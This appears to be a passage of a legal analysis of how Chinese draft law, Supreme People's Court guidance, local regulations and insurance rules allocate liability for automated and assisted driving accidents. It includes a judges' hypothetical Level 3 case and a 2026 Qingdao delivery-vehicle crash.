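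In 2021 the Ministry of Public Security proposed determining the liability of the driver and of the company that developed the driving system, for accidents as well as violations. That wording never became law, and the 2026 draft replaces the developer with the manufacturer or importer.

Zheng Fei, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told Caijing that under the new draft's logic, whoever controls the car is responsible, and that the company closest to the data should bear the burden of proof. This is a good reason to hold the carmaker liable rather than the driver, but a weaker reason to choose the carmaker over a separate software firm, which may have more control and be closer to the data.

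The draft may still allow the software firm to be held liable. Article 93 requires the producers and sellers of defective vehicles and vehicle parts to pay compensation "according to law". If driving software counts as a part, the firm that wrote it is a producer. The firm would argue that "according to law" only refers back to the existing product liability rules, and it might well win.

### What the courts are doing

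On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its first guidance on disputes involving AI. National Business Daily (每日经济新闻, 2026) summarises it in *“临危甩锅”成历史！*. Under the guidance, the ordinary accident rules apply to automated cars, and courts should uphold product liability claims against the producer or seller when a defect caused the accident. Courts can also require producers, sellers and operators to hand over complete driving records, as far as the case needs them. That should help a pedestrian who has no data, but the pedestrian must still prove the defect from whatever records the company hands over.

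The guidance is most specific about assisted driving, where a human is still the driver. If a defect and the driver's carelessness together caused the harm, the victim can sue the driver and the producer or seller at the same time. According to a second report from the newspaper, *最高法明确智能驾驶汽车致损责任承担规则*, one basis for this is Article 1172 of the Civil Code.

Article 1172 generally makes each wrongdoer liable only for its own share, so the pedestrian would not recover the driver's share if the driver had no money. The guidance also cites other provisions, so courts may be able to protect the pedestrian better.

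There seems to be no published Chinese civil judgment from 2025 or 2026 that divides liability for an automated or assisted driving accident. In February 2026, the Supreme People's Court published a guiding case about a man named Wang, but it was a criminal case of dangerous driving. It established that a person who switches on driver assistance is still the driver and has to keep the car safe.

Judges at the Beijing Financial Court have explained how they would decide a civil case over a hypothetical accident, as China National Radio (2026) reports in *智能驾驶发生交通事故谁来赔？*. Liu owns a Level 3 car with 2 million yuan of third-party insurance and lends it to Zhou. The car badly injures a pedestrian while its system is driving, a few days after the carmaker remotely updated the driving algorithm. The logs show that the system asked Zhou to take over, but Zhou says there was no time to react.

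Judge Lin Wenbiao would look at whether the human or the system was driving and which had control. If the system was driving and had not prompted the driver to take over, the carmaker bears product liability. If it had, and the driver failed to respond within a reasonable time, responsibility returns to the driver. In the invented case, Lin finds that the driver, Zhou, responded too slowly and that the system was defective, so Zhou and the carmaker share the loss in proportion to fault. Liu was not at fault for lending the car and pays nothing.

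Judge Wang Sisi adds that none of this changes the order of payment. The compulsory insurer pays first, then the commercial insurer, then the vehicle's side, and an insurer can't refuse to pay because the carmaker is responsible for the traffic violation. Those who have paid, including insurers, can then seek to recover the money from the carmaker, although Wang doesn't discuss whether the compulsory insurer has the same right as the commercial one.

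Lin's test would help the taxi operator a lot. The software was driving and issued no request for human help, so the carmaker would bear product liability, apparently without a long argument about what was wrong with the program. But Lin was explaining a simulated case to a radio station. In a real case, a carmaker would insist on the ordinary requirement that the product be defective, which the Supreme People's Court's guidance keeps.

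### When the insurance is missing

The draft law would extend compulsory insurance to automated cars, but the central government has yet to write the detailed rules. An accident in Qingdao on 22 June 2026 shows why such insurance matters. Legal Daily (法治日报, 2026) reports in *应对自动驾驶，保险制度如何跟上* that a driverless delivery vehicle ran into the back of a Tesla waiting at a red light and pushed it into the car in front. The Tesla's owner suffered a head injury, and the repair estimate was 240,000 yuan.

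The police held the delivery vehicle's operator fully responsible for the accident, although the vehicle had no driver. But the vehicle had no compulsory insurance. The operator said it couldn't buy any without an ordinary vehicle licence. It had 3 million yuan of public liability cover and offered the Tesla's owner 100,000 yuan to settle, which the owner refused.

The draft may not fix this gap. Its insurance article covers automated cars, but Article 103 leaves the management of special-purpose driverless vehicles to separate rules, and a delivery vehicle could easily count as special-purpose.

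Insurers also lack the data to price the risk. National Business Daily's August report, *道交法修订草案迎审议*, quotes Zhou Yanfang of the insurer China Pacific as saying that few Level 3 cars are on the road and that disputed accidents yield little usable data. Zhou also raises the case of software injuring the person in the driver's seat. Third-party insurance doesn't normally cover that person, who might also have to pay the other victims under Shenzhen's rule.

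Shi Guanbin moved on from legal personality to the practical difficulties with liability and how to solve them in *自动驾驶汽车侵权责任的承担：实践困境及其破解* (2026). The paper appeared in a journal series on the Civil Code and AI that Wang Liming edits.

### The rules beside Yuan's chain

Chinese rules now hold users, one of the links in Yuan's chain, liable mainly when they sit in the driver's seat. Under Shenzhen's regulations, a taxi passenger pays no compensation for an accident, while the driver of a private Level 4 car is the first to pay.

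The operator bears the most liability to the victim. *Liability for Autonomous Vehicle Torts* objects that making owners and managers pay first separates liability from control, and would put most of the liability at Levels 4 and 5 on manufacturers, operators and system providers. This objection seems too quick, because the party that pays first may not bear the final loss. The victim needs prompt payment, and the operator is easy to find. The objection has force only when the operator can't recover the money from those responsible, which will happen often if operators can't prove defects.

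Carmakers have become more central to liability. The draft law would hold them responsible for traffic violations, and the Supreme People's Court has confirmed that victims can sue them over defects. The rules give much less attention to the designer, with whom Yuan's proposal starts. Shenzhen's regulations encourage insurers to cover risks along "the whole chain", from design and manufacturing to "data and algorithm services". This closely resembles Yuan's proposal, but it appears in an article about insurance, and the liability articles name only the manufacturer and seller.

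There is no evidence that Yuan influenced any of these rules. Beijing's explanatory note refers to existing law, national pilot policies and the city's experience with its test zone. Ordinary product liability law is enough to explain Shenzhen's right of recourse.

The closest parallel is with Yuan's principle of piercing the AI veil. Judge Lin described a Level 3 car as having two qualified drivers, the human and the car itself, a description many opponents of AI personality would not accept. Lin then assigned the car's share of the liability to the carmaker.
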